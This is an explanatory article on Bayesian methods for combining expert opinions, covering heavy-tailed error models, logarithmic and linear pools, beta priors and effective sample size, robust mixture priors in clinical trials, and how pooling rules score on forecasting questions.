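Gagnon and Desgagné (2024), in *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers*, report that statisticians typically recommend about 4 degrees of freedom for t errors. This gives an efficiency of around 90%, so the estimate's variance is about 11% larger than necessary when the errors are normal. On the panel of five, using log-odds and the same scale as for the Huber weights (0.382), t errors with 4 degrees of freedom give 13.4% when the fifth expert says 0.01% and 13.9% when they say 99.99%. One step of Huber weighting gave 12.1% and 16.0%. The geometric mean of the other four experts' odds is 13.9%, so the fifth expert has almost no effect on the t model's result.

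Suppose six experts estimate the same quantity. Five estimates are 1.5, 2.6, 0.3, 0.9 and 2.2, and the sixth, z, moves away from the rest. The errors follow a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and a scale of 1.

| z | Posterior mean, t errors | Posterior mean, normal errors | Weight of z, t errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.61 | 1.58 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 1.83 | 2.08 | 0.40 |
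| 10 | 1.68 | 2.92 | 0.08 |
| 25.5 | 1.57 | 5.50 | 0.01 |
| Towards infinity | 1.51 | Towards infinity | 0 |

With normal errors, the result at z = 25.5 is more than twice the largest of the other five numbers. With t errors, the sixth number distorts the estimate most when it is moderately wrong. The estimate is 0.32 above the limit of 1.51 at z = 5, but only 0.06 above it at z = 25.5. A bribed expert who knows that the forecaster is using this model would therefore have more influence with a moderate lie than with an extreme one. Like trimming, the model also discounts an honest expert who has evidence the others lack.

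In *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions*, Dennis Lindley applied the idea to the opinions of several people who each state a mean and a standard deviation for the same quantity. He used t distributions instead of the usual least-squares method, which assumes normal errors.

### Which source gives way?

When two sources conflict, the model gives more weight to the one with lighter tails. A t density with v degrees of freedom falls in proportion to r^−(v+1) at large distances r, so fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails. Suppose expert A's errors have 5 degrees of freedom and expert B's have 3, both with a scale of 1. If their estimates are 10 units apart, the posterior density at A's estimate is about 8 times the density at B's. At 100 units apart, it is about 720 times. At large distances, this ratio grows in proportion to the distance raised to the power of the difference in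 degrees of freedom. If one source has normal errors and the other has t errors, the model discounts the t source at large distances, because a normal density falls faster than any power of the distance.

If the tails are equal, the model doesn't discount either expert's estimate in favor of the other. For the earlier experts at 0 and 10, now with 5 degrees of freedom each, the posterior has two peaks, at 0.53 and 9.47, each 5.8 times as high as the point midway between them. When two experts have the same scale and v degrees of freedom, the second peak appears once their estimates are more than 2√v times that scale apart, which is 4.5 here. The posterior mean is still 5, so reporting only the mean hides the disagreement, as the normal model does.

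The rule depends on the tails of an expert's error distribution, not its width, so it may not discount an overconfident expert. In the earlier example of two experts with means of 0 and 10 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, the logarithmic pool had a mean of 9.9. If both experts instead have t errors with 5 degrees of freedom, with the standard deviations as scales, the posterior density is still about 865,000 times higher at 10 than at 0, because 0 is 100 scale units from the second expert's mean. If the second expert's degrees of freedom are lowered to 1, the two densities are about equal, and most of the probability moves to near 0 because that peak is much wider.

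The degrees of freedom therefore reflect how much the decision maker trusts an expert's stated uncertainty. An expert with a long, well-calibrated record can have many, and an expert whose 90% ranges often miss the true value should have few. Giving every expert the same number, the usual default, means assuming that they are all equally prone to gross errors.

### Opposed groups and small panels

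Two experts close together can outvote one, because their tails multiply. Suppose three experts say 0 and two say 10, and their errors follow a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and a scale of 1. The posterior density at 0 is 9,261 times the density at 10, and the highest peak is at about 0.3. With normal errors, the peak would be at 4. The t model turns a majority of one expert into near certainty, which is hard to defend if two schools of thought disagree on the question. The calculation also assumes that the experts' errors are independent. If the three who say 0 all relied on one report, the t model cannot detect this, and it will reject a well-informed minority more firmly than an average would.

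So far the scale has been known. When the decision maker has to estimate it from the same opinions, a distant opinion could also mean that the whole panel is imprecise. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (Gagnon, 2025) shows how this limits the t distribution with v degrees of freedom. If all the experts share a scale s, each ordinary opinion contributes a factor of 1/s to the posterior, which keeps the scale small. As an outlier moves away, its value drops out of the posterior but leaves a factor of sᵛ, which pushes the scale up. To discount outliers, the model thus needs more than v ordinary opinions for each one, so outliers must make up less than 1/(v + 1) of the opinions.

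| Degrees of freedom | Outliers must be fewer than | Smallest panel that copes with one outlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 in 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 1 in 11 | 12 |

A panel of five is slightly too small for the usual 4 degrees of freedom. The panel of six in the earlier example, with 5 degrees of freedom, would also be too small if the scale were unknown. These limits apply when the prior on the scale is vague. Gagnon notes that an informative prior relaxes them, so for a small panel it is worth setting the scale from past errors.

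Gagnon tested the limit by fitting a line to 20 data points with 10 degrees of freedom. The model resisted one outlier. Two outliers made up 10% of the data, slightly over the limit of 1 in 11, and the estimate behaved differently than it had with one. With three, the estimate rose much as the normal model's did. Heavier tails raise the breakdown point but make the estimate less efficient when there are no outliers.

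Statisticians call the t model's behaviour partial robustness, because each outlier still has some effect on the scale. Whole robustness, where that effect disappears, requires even heavier tails. Gagnon recommends a distribution that matches the bell curve in the middle and has tails that fall roughly like 1/r, with an extra logarithmic term that keeps the total probability finite. It works even when up to half of the data are outliers. Its density has a kink where the two parts join, which can slow the computation. Gagnon also notes that in some situations it does little better than a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom.

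### Gaps in the theory

O'Hagan and Pericchi warned in 2012 that the proofs were far from covering models as complex as those in everyday use. Since then, statisticians have extended the results to linear regression and several other families of models. A difficulty remains for panels whose members each answer several related questions. *Outlier-Robust Bayesian Multivariate Analysis with Correlation-Intact Sandwich Mixture* (2025) proves that the typical heavy-tailed models for several quantities at once do not reject outliers completely, and proposes a model that does under certain conditions.

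The theorems also describe what happens as an outlier moves infinitely far away, but real disagreements are often moderate. Gagnon and Desgagné give an example from an experiment that timed rats going through a box after different numbers of electric shocks. Many of the points were outliers, but none was very far away. The wholly robust model was still quite sensitive to them, while a t model with about 1 degree of freedom handled them well. Tukey's biweight, a non-Bayesian method that gives no weight to points beyond a fixed distance, estimated the slope at −0.41, compared with about −0.61 with normal errors. No proper probability distribution can reproduce that cut-off, because the tails would have to stay level forever, making the total probability infinite.

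In a simulation in *Robust high-dimensional Bayesian regression with non-Gaussian errors under global–local shrinkage priors* (2026), the heavy-tailed model was less accurate than the normal model until the outlier became large. As one data point moved from 0 to 30 standard deviations out of place, the normal model's error rose from 0.38 to 0.66, while the heavy-tailed model's stayed near 0.47.

Heavy tails can also go into the distribution that describes a group, such as the experts' biases in a hierarchical model, so that an exceptional member's estimate is pulled less toward the group's average. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) uses 18 baseball players' batting averages from early in the 1970 season. Roberto Clemente began with 0.400 and averaged 0.346 for the rest of the season. A model with a normal distribution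 of ability across players predicted 0.290, and one with a Cauchy distribution (a t distribution with 1 degree of freedom) predicted 0.314. Over all 18 players, the Cauchy model's mean squared error was 5% lower. But it did worse for Thurman Munson, who started at 0.178 and then hit 0.316. The normal model predicted 0.245 and the Cauchy model 0.238, because heavy tails also keep the estimate closer to a low start that was only bad luck.

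## How does a pooled opinion become a prior in a Bayesian analysis?

Bayes' theorem works the same way whether the prior came from one person or a panel. The forecaster pools the opinions, then either multiplies the pooled odds by the likelihood ratio or multiplies the pooled distribution by the likelihood and normalizes the result. The choice of pooling rule can still make a large difference to the posterior.

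### The probability of an event

In the earlier panel of five, four experts gave probabilities of 10% to 20% and the fifth gave 0.01%. Suppose a test then gives a result that is 20 times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't.

| Rule | Prior | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 0.037 | 0.73 | 42% |
| Linear pool | 11.4% | 0.129 | 2.57 | 72% |
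| Median | 12% | 0.136 | 2.73 | 73% |

After seeing the same evidence, one forecaster thinks the event will probably not happen and the other two think it probably will. The median's odds are 3.7 times those of the geometric mean before the test, and they stay 3.7 times as high after it and after any further evidence. To become 95% sure of the event, someone who started from the median needs a total likelihood ratio of about 140, while someone who started from the geometric mean needs about 520.

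The pooling rule can matter more than the data. If the fifth expert had said 0.000001%, the geometric mean of the odds would have given a prior of 0.6%, and the test would have raised it only to 10%. With the median, the test would still raise the probability from 12% to 73%. The two priors' odds would differ by a factor of 23, which is more than the factor of 20 by which the test multiplies the odds.

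The test result is also evidence about the fifth expert, who expected it less than the others did. A forecaster who uses the linear pool and also updates the weights by Raiffa's theorem would cut the fifth expert's weight from 20% to about 6%. The geometric mean has no such mechanism, so anyone who uses it has to decide how to treat the 0.01% estimate before the data arrive.

### Two experts and ten patients

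For a proportion, such as the share θ of patients who respond to a drug, the usual prior is a beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to

θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1)

and a mean of a/(a + b). If y of n patients respond, the posterior is Beta(a + y, b + n − y), so updating is just a matter of adding the successes to a and the failures to b.

Suppose an optimist's prior is Beta(8, 2), with a mean of 80%, and a pessimist's is Beta(2, 8), with a mean of 20%. Seven of ten patients then respond.

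The equal-weight logarithmic pool multiplies the square roots of the two densities. This averages the exponents, so the pool is another beta distribution whose a and b are the averages of the experts' values. Here the pool is Beta(5, 5). Using it as the prior and adding the data gives a Beta(12, 8) posterior, with a mean of 60%.

The equal-weight linear pool is half of one distribution plus half of the other. Each half updates separately, to Beta(15, 5) for the optimist and Beta(9, 11) for the pessimist, with means of 75% and 45%. The weights change too, in proportion to the probability that each expert's prior gave to the data. The optimist's prior gave exactly seven responses a probability of 14.9%, and the pessimist's gave it 1.0%. The optimist's weight therefore rises from 0.5 to about 0.93, and the posterior mean is

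0.93 × 75% + 0.07 × 45% ≈ 73%

The results differ because the two pools rest on different assumptions about the disagreement. The logarithmic pool matches the belief of someone who has seen the average of the two experts' evidence, and its weights stay at one half regardless of the data. The linear pool matches the belief of someone who thinks one of the experts is right but doesn't yet know which, so its weights can shift toward the expert whose prior better predicted the data.

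Neither assumption is always safe. If five of the ten patients had responded, both pools would have a posterior mean of 50%, but the linear pool's posterior would peak near 34% and 66% and dip at 50%, the observed response rate. Two peaks make sense if the experts represent rival theories, for instance that the drug either reaches its target or doesn't, but make little sense if one expert is guessing too high and the other too low.

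More data of the same kind shrink the gap:

| Responses | Logarithmic pool, posterior mean | Linear pool, posterior mean | Optimist's weight in the linear pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 of 10 | 60% | 73% | 93% |
| 70 of 100 | 68% | 71% | 99.0% |
| 700 of 1,000 | 69.8% | 70.1% | 99.4% |

For a single event, by contrast, the gap in odds between different priors never closes. A proportion has many possible values, and a large enough sample rules out those far from the truth, whichever prior the analyst started with.

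### Why not just multiply the priors?

Multiplying the two experts' densities without weights adds the exponents, which gives Beta(9, 9), a much narrower distribution than Beta(5, 5). After updating on the ten patients, its mean is 57%.

As with single events, this is right only if the experts have independent evidence. For example, if both experts began with a uniform distribution, Beta(1, 1), and the optimist saw seven of eight patients respond while the pessimist saw one of eight different patients respond, then Beta(9, 9) correctly combines the results from all sixteen patients.

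However, experts often know the same things. Suppose both have read only about the same eight patients, seven of whom responded, so both hold Beta(8, 2). Multiplying their opinions gives Beta(15, 3), as if fourteen of sixteen patients had responded, while the logarithmic pool stays at Beta(8, 2). Multiplying also double-counts any shared starting belief that isn't uniform. If the optimist and the pessimist had both started from Beta(2, 2), the correct combination would be Beta(8, 8), because the shared prior should count only once.

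### How much data is a prior worth?

A prior's effective sample size is the number of observations that would carry the same amount of information. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) explains that this is a + b for a Beta(a, b) prior. One justification is that the posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the observed share, with weights proportional to a + b and the number of real observations, n. A Beta(5, 5) prior carries as much information as ten patients, so with ten real patients the posterior mean is halfway between the prior mean of 50% and the observed share of 70%.

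This helps to test whether experts mean what they say. If an expert gives a mean m and a standard deviation s for a proportion, the matching beta distribution is worth

m(1 − m)/s² − 1

observations. Somebody who says "35%, give or take 10 percentage points" is therefore claiming knowledge worth about 22 patients. The analyst can ask whether the results of 22 new patients really should count as much as the expert's opinion. If the expert would abandon the 35% after five, the stated range is too narrow.

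Priors of this kind can reduce the number of patients a trial needs. Neuenschwander and colleagues describe a trial of secukinumab for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. The investigators based their prior for the placebo response on data from eight earlier trials, so they could give the drug to 24 patients and the placebo to only six.

The logarithmic pool of several beta priors has an effective sample size equal to the weighted average of the experts' effective sample sizes. The optimist's and pessimist's priors each carry as much information as ten patients, so their pool does too, just as it would if the two had agreed completely. This size depends on how confident each expert is but not on how much they disagree.

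It is harder to calculate how many patients the linear pool is worth, because the worth of a mixture is not the average of its parts. One of the three methods listed in *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) is to find the standard distribution with the same mean and variance. The linear pool of the optimist and the pessimist has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 32 percentage points, and the matching beta distribution is worth only 1.4 patients. But a prior of that size centred on 50% would have given a posterior mean of 68%, just below the observed 70%. The linear pool gave 73%, because once the data favour the optimist, that expert's ten patients count almost in full.

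Different definitions of how many observations a prior is worth can also give very different answers. Neuenschwander and colleagues consider an equal mixture of two bell curves, each worth 25 observations. Two methods give 12.5 for the mixture, and another gives zero because it uses only the curvature in the middle, where the mixture happens to be flat. Their own measure gives 13.7. It is the only one they examined that passes a sensible test, which is that after N new observations, the posterior's expected worth should equal the prior's worth plus N.

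### Choosing the weights without data

When the experts' opinions are beta distributions, the logarithmic pool's mean is a weighted average of their means. Each expert's weight is multiplied by the number of observations their prior is worth, so experts with equal weights can have unequal influence. Carvalho and colleagues show this effect in an example from Savchuk and Martz (1994), where four experts estimated the probability that a certain unit would survive. The experts gave only their means, and for each one Savchuk and Martz used the beta distribution with that mean and the greatest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is.

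| Expert | Mean | Beta distribution | Worth in trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95% | (18.10, 0.955) | 19.1 |
| B | 80% | (3.44, 0.860) | 4.3 |
| C | 90% | (8.32, 0.924) | 9.2 |
| D | 70% | (1.98, 0.848) | 2.8 |

The plain average of the means is 84%, but the equal-weight logarithmic pool has a mean of 90%, because expert A has more than half of the influence. Expert A never claimed to know more than the others, but the method used to fill in the missing uncertainty produces narrow distributions when the mean is close to 100%, which gives expert A extra influence.

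Carvalho and colleagues compare several ways to set the weights. One is to choose the weights that give the pooled distribution the greatest entropy, on the grounds that an analyst who knows nothing about the experts' reliability should claim as little as possible. This gives all the weight to expert D, who has the widest distribution. For bell curves, maximising entropy always selects the widest one, so the method favours the vaguest expert and ignores the others.

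A different method minimises the total Kullback-Leibler divergence between the experts' distributions and the pool. Exactly one pooled distribution always achieves this minimum, although more than one set of weights may produce it. In the survival example, the method gives 96% of the weight to B, 4% to A and nothing to C or D, so the pool is close to B's opinion alone even though the method counts the divergence from all four experts.

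The results can also depend on an arbitrary choice of curve to represent each study. *Combining probability distributions* (de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, pools six studies of how common HIV is among men who have sex with men in Brazil, with estimates from 7% to 24%. With beta distributions, minimum divergence gave two of the studies weights of 53% and 47%, and the pooled estimate was 13%. Bell curves with practically the same means and intervals changed the weights to 17% and 83% and the estimate to 16%. Maximum entropy selected the smallest study with either curve, giving an estimate of 24%.

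Equal weights have a different problem in that example, because they give a pooled distribution that is far too narrow to use as a prior for the next study. With beta distributions, the pooled estimate is 15.0% with a 95% interval from 12.5% to 17.6%, and the estimates from all six studies lie outside that interval.

### Letting the data choose the weights

Carvalho and colleagues prefer to treat the weights themselves as unknown. The analyst gives them a prior, such as a Dirichlet distribution, the standard choice for shares that add up to one. After the data y arrive, Bayes' theorem updates θ and the weights together:

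posterior for the weights ∝ prior for the weights × probability of y under the pool with those weights

Weights that make the observed data more probable gain credibility. Like the earlier models of experts' biases, this one is hierarchical.

In the survival example, nine of ten test units survived:

| Method | Weights of A, B, C and D | Prior mean and 95% interval | Posterior mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
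| Equal weights | 25% each | 90% (64% to 100%) | 90% |
| Maximum entropy | 0, 0, 0, 100% | 70% (17% to 99%) | 86% |
| Minimum divergence | 4%, 96%, 0, 0 | 82% (42% to 100%) | 87% |
| Hierarchical, after the data | 26%, 24%, 27%, 23% | 86% (40% to 100%) | 89% |

The hierarchical prior is wider than the equal-weight pool because it allows for the analyst's uncertainty about which experts to trust. It also gives every expert some weight, which Carvalho and colleagues consider an advantage over methods that exclude people. But the ten trials barely moved the weights from equality, because the four experts' priors gave similar probabilities to nine survivals, from 16% to 26%.

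Often no amount of data can distinguish one set of expert weights from another. The pooled beta distribution in this example depends on the weights only through the weighted averages of the experts' a and b. Four weights that add up to one leave three free choices, so many sets of weights produce exactly the same pool. For example, weights of 26.6% for A, 0% for B, 26.7% for C and 46.7% for D give the same prior as 25% each, so test results cannot show whether B deserves a quarter of the weight or none. Statisticians call such weights not identifiable.

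Even with two experts and a sample large enough to reveal θ almost exactly, the data are weak evidence about who is reliable in general, because θ is a single number. In simulations with three experts whose means were 10%, 50% and 90%, Carvalho and colleagues found substantial uncertainty about the weights even with very large samples. Learning which experts are reliable requires many different questions, which is why Cooke's method scores them on about ten.

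An example in the earlier version of the paper shows how weighting experts by their predictions can fail. Five experts' priors for a proportion have means of 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 90%, and five of ten trials succeed. If the weights are based on the probability that each prior gave to this result, the expert who said 50% gets 71% of the weight, but the logarithmic pool has a mean of 31%. The expert who said 20% got only 9.5% of the weight but had most of the influence, because that expert's prior was worth 399 trials, compared with 24 for the expert who said 50%. De Carvalho and colleagues conclude that there is no hope of learning the weights reliably from these data. The example also suggests that these weights suit a linear pool better, since a linear pool with the same weights has a mean of 53%.

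The hierarchical method is more persuasive when two sources of prior information conflict. Carvalho and colleagues analyse a 1978 influenza outbreak at an English boarding school, where 512 of 763 boys fell ill. They wanted to estimate how many people one case infects at the start of an outbreak. Published studies of influenza supplied an informative prior for this number, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.05. Vague priors on the rates of infection and recovery implied a second, much wider prior.

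With no weight on the published studies, the estimate was 3.0 (interval 2.3 to 3.8). Equal weights gave the lowest estimate and predicted too few cases. When the weight was unknown, the data raised the vague prior's share from an average of 50% to 77%, and the estimate lay between the other two. This shift is reasonable for an unusual epidemic, which probably spread fast because the boys had never been exposed to the strain. However, the 95% interval for that share ran from 21% to 99%, so one outbreak supports a shift away from the literature but gives little information about how large that shift should be.

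Sometimes the weights have little effect on the results. In a model of the bowhead whale population, the estimated weight was 0.40 with an interval from 0.02 to 0.91, but Carvalho and colleagues found that the results hardly changed when they fixed it at values from 0 to 1. An analyst can run this check in minutes, and it may prevent a long argument about weights.

### Treating the answers as data

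The analyst can avoid choosing a pooling rule by modelling the experts' answers, as in the additive error model. Albert, Donnet and colleagues (2012) build a prior this way in *Combining Expert Opinions in Prior Elicitation*, treating the answers as data in a hierarchical model that allows for several sources of variation and for dependence between experts. The posterior from that model then becomes the prior for analysing the real observations.

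One of the two applications is about how long PhD students in one school take to submit their theses. The model has three levels of variation, and the times follow a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve.

In a simplified version of the method with two levels, suppose three supervisors in one department say that a typical thesis takes four years, and one supervisor elsewhere says six. The plain geometric mean is 4.4 years. Assume that departments differ from the truth with a standard deviation of 0.2 in the logarithm, and that supervisors differ from their department by the same amount. The average of the three colleagues' answers has a variance of 0.04 + 0.04/3, or 0.053, and the other supervisor's answer has a variance of 0.08. The weights are then 60% and 40%, instead of 75% and 25%, and the pooled estimate is 4.7 years. The three colleagues count for less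 than three independent opinions because they share their department's deviation from the truth.

The result is a bell curve for the logarithm of the typical time, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Suppose the school's records show that ten students' times have a geometric mean of five years, and that the logarithms of individual times have a standard deviation of 0.3. The expert prior counts as much as data from about 2.8 students, so the posterior estimate is 4.9 years.

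Hartley and French credit the model by Albert and colleagues with making this approach more tractable. They also repeat two criticisms from the paper's published discussion, that the model doesn't correct experts known to be miscalibrated and that it gives no method for sorting experts into groups that think alike. Their own model is meant to do both, using a clustering algorithm to form the groups. Early Bayesian models that ignored these issues often produced very narrow posteriors, which become overconfident priors in the second stage.

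### Guarding against a badly wrong prior

A whole panel can be wrong. When the data and the prior point to clearly different answers, statisticians speak of prior-data conflict. *On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors* (2026) describes the usual protection in clinical trials, which is to mix the informative prior with a weakly informative one:

prior = (1 − v) × pooled prior + v × vague prior

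The weight v is the analyst's probability, before seeing the data, that the pooled prior is irrelevant. This prior is a linear pool with one extra member who knows almost nothing, so the weights update as already described.

Suppose the pooled prior for a response rate is Beta(16, 4), which has a mean of 80% and carries as much weight as data from 20 patients. The analyst mixes this prior with a uniform distribution, giving the uniform 20% of the weight. Twenty patients then receive the drug.

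| Responses | Posterior mean without the vague part | Posterior mean with it | Final weight of the pooled prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 80% | 93% |
| 12 of 20 | 70% | 68% | 78% |
| 4 of 20 | 50% | 23% | 0.5% |

In the last row, the unprotected analysis gives 50%, which neither the experts nor the data support. The mixture gives the experts' opinion almost no weight and follows the data. When the experts are right, using the mixture loses almost nothing. It does worse in the middle row, where a panel that was wrong by 20 percentage points still moves the estimate by 8. Like a heavy-tailed error model, the mixture handles large errors well but moderate ones poorly.

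The vague part of the mixture must not be too vague. For a proportion, the uniform distribution is a natural limit, but a quantity such as a change in blood pressure has none. Suppose the pooled prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the data give an estimate of 10 with a standard error of 1, and each part of the mixture starts with half the weight. If the vague part has a standard deviation of 10, the pooled prior's final weight is practically zero, as it should be. If the vague part has a standard deviation of a trillion, the pooled prior ends with 91% of the weight, even though its mean is ten standard deviations from the estimate. This is a form of Lindley's paradox, and it happens because the vague part spreads its probability so thinly that it gives the observed result an even lower probability density than the pooled prior does.

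Trial statisticians therefore often make the vague part of the prior worth a single observation, and *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) finds that this choice adapts faster when the prior is wrong. However, Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, point out that a prior worth one observation still has a centre, which affects the results. In their example, a trial has 150 patients on a drug and 50 on a placebo. If the true response is very far above the centre in both groups, the vague prior pulls the estimate for the smaller placebo group down more than the estimate for the drug group, so the drug looks better than it is. The false positive rate approaches 100% as the true response moves further from the centre.

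Ratta and colleagues propose choosing the vague part's width and the pooled prior's weight together. Making a wide vague part ten times wider divides the probability it gives to any particular result by about ten, so the analyst can compensate by lowering the pooled prior's starting odds by the same factor. They show that many such pairs of width and weight lead to practically identical posteriors, and that a very wide vague part then works without the paradox. The starting weight no longer simply reflects trust in the experts, which may make it harder to explain to people outside the analysis.

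*Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) includes a method in which the analyst looks at the data, then mixes in a vague prior with the smallest weight that removes the conflict between the data and the experts' prior. The experts' prior keeps its full influence when it fits the data. But the analyst uses the data twice, to set the prior and to update it, so the posterior is likely to be too narrow.

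### Checks before and after the data

The analyst first checks whether the experts already knew the data. Suppose an expert who started from a uniform distribution has seen the results for the ten patients, seven of whom responded, and reports Beta(8, 4). Updating this on the same ten patients gives Beta(15, 7), so the prior and data together appear to be worth 22 patients instead of 12. The standard deviation falls from 13 to 10 percentage points even though there is no new information.

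When data are public, it can be hard to avoid using them in both the prior and the likelihood. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* interviewed eight experts about steel flows in the US economy in 2012, pooled their distributions with weights based on test questions, and updated the pooled prior with figures from the US Geological Survey and the World Steel Association. Industry experts may well have read such statistics already. It helps to ask what each opinion is based on, then either leave the overlapping figures out of the likelihood or ask the experts what they would have thought without them.

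The next check is to plot the pooled prior, each expert's prior and the likelihood on the same axes, with the likelihood rescaled so that the area under it is one. Plotting the experts separately matters, because a pool can look compatible with data that contradict one of its members. Penn (2026), in *bayprior*, a software package for priors in clinical trials, measures conflict as

z = (data mean − prior mean) / √(prior variance + squared standard error of the data)

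For the ten patients, the logarithmic pool Beta(5, 5) gives z = 1.0, which is no cause for concern. The optimist's prior alone gives 0.5, but the pessimist's alone gives 2.7, a distance that would arise by chance less than once in 100 times. Checking only the pool would not reveal this conflict between the pessimist's prior and the data. A small z also doesn't prove that a prior is good, because with ten patients the standard error is so large that only a very poor prior would fail the check.

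Penn also recommends using the Bhattacharyya coefficient to measure how much the experts' distributions overlap before pooling them. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. For two experts with equal weights, it equals Z, the rescaling sum of the logarithmic pool. The coefficient for the optimist and the pessimist is 0.11. Penn warns that when overlap is low, pooling may hide a real disagreement that the analyst should report separately.

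The last check is to repeat the whole analysis with other priors. For the ten patients, the results are:

| Prior | Posterior mean | Probability that more than half of all patients would respond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimist, Beta(8, 2) | 75% | 99% |
| Linear pool | 73% | 95% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 67% | 89% |
| Logarithmic pool, Beta(5, 5) | 60% | 82% |
| Unweighted product, Beta(9, 9) | 57% | 78% |
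| Pessimist, Beta(2, 8) | 45% | 32% |

If a company will run a larger trial only when it is 90% sure that most patients would respond, it would run the trial using the linear pool as its prior but not using the logarithmic pool. Data from ten patients cannot settle the question when the experts disagree this much.

The choice of pool matters far less when the experts are closer together. In Penn's invented cancer trial, two clinicians expect response rates of 30% and 42%, with standard deviations of 8 and 10 percentage points. After 18 of 40 patients respond, the posterior mean is about 42% with the linear pool and 41% with the logarithmic pool. Penn also checks the data against a sceptical prior centred on a 20% response rate and an enthusiastic one centred on 45%, and finds mild conflict with the first and none with the second.

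Such checks lose much of their value if the analyst picks the pooling rule after seeing which one gives the preferred answer. According to Becaris Publishing, the FDA expects drug companies to specify their priors beforehand in the trial protocol, look for prior-data conflict and repeat the analysis under plausible alternatives, as set out in its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The law firm Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials* adds that the draft lists mixture priors among the protections against conflict and uses effective sample size to measure how much a prior contributes.

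## Which rules have forecast best on real questions?

An analyst who must choose a pooling rule in advance can check how each rule has done on questions whose answers are now known. Most such tests use yes-or-no questions, such as whether a government will fall by a certain date. Researchers collect the forecasts that people or computer programs made beforehand, pool them by several rules and score each pooled forecast.

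### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome,

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the logarithmic loss from the section on track records, −ln of the probability given to what happened. Both are penalties, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69.

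| Probability given to an event that happens | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| One in a million | 1.000 | 13.82 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

The Brier score cannot exceed 1, so if an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 10% chance, a lower forecast would have added at most 0.19 to the score. The logarithmic score has no upper limit, and when the event happens it rises by 2.3 for each factor of ten by which the forecast was lower. Giving a one-in-a-million chance to an event that happens adds about as much to the total score as twenty forecasts of 50%.

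This severity follows from Bayes' theorem. If we are unsure which of two forecasters to trust, each outcome multiplies our odds favoring one over the other by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. The difference between their total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the product of these ratios. A forecaster who gave 0% to something that happened gets an infinitely bad score because no later success could restore our trust.

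Both scores reward honesty. If an event's true probability is q, a forecaster who reports p instead raises their expected Brier score by (p − q)² and their expected logarithmic score by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q. Both penalties are zero only when p equals q.

Each score also has a matching pooling rule, which guarantees the largest expected improvement over following one of the experts at random. Suppose one expert says 10% and another says 50%. The arithmetic mean, 30%, lowers the expected Brier score by 0.04 whether or not the event happens, and no other forecast guarantees a larger gain. Under the logarithmic score, the best guarantee comes from the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 25% and improves the expected score by 0.11 either way. Neyman and Roughgarden proved that these pairings hold in general.

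The guarantee for the arithmetic mean holds because squared error is a convex function of the probability. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out that this argument does not apply to averages of log-odds. In the example, 25% gets a Brier score of 0.56 if the event happens, worse than the 0.53 expected from picking an expert at random. But doing better than a random expert is a low bar, and on real questions the geometric mean of the odds has often had a better Brier score than the arithmetic mean too.

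### Tests on human forecasters

In 2014, Satopää and colleagues tested their extremised geometric mean of the odds on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events from more than 1,300 people, and it had the best Brier score of the methods they compared. The plain geometric mean of the odds beat the arithmetic mean and the median but did worse than some more complicated methods. The sample was small and covered only one kind of event, and the winning rule was the researchers' own.

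Simon M, an online commentator on forecasting, ran a larger test on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. A typical question had 78 forecasters. The test pooled their forecasts with equal weights and then again with more weight on recent forecasts:

| Rule | Brier, equal weights | Logarithmic, equal weights | Brier, recency weights | Logarithmic, recency weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
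| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.409 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.438 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised by 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.430 | 0.115 | 0.386 |

A logarithmic score of 0.409 means that the forecasts gave what actually happened a probability of 66.4%, as a geometric average over the questions. The arithmetic mean gave 64.5%. Weighting recent forecasts more heavily raised the 66.4% to 69.1%, a larger gain than that from switching from the arithmetic mean.

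With recency weights, extremising by a factor of 2.5 slightly improved the Brier score but made the logarithmic score clearly worse, because the losses from a few confident misses outweighed the many small gains. On more recent questions, a factor of 1.5 did better than no extremising. Simon M objected that one can nearly always find a helpful factor in hindsight. Metaculus forecasters were markedly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so a factor that suited the old questions might not suit new ones. When Simon M chose the factor from the previous 100 questions each time, the extremised forecasts were practically indistinguishable from the median and the plain geometric mean over about 200 questions.

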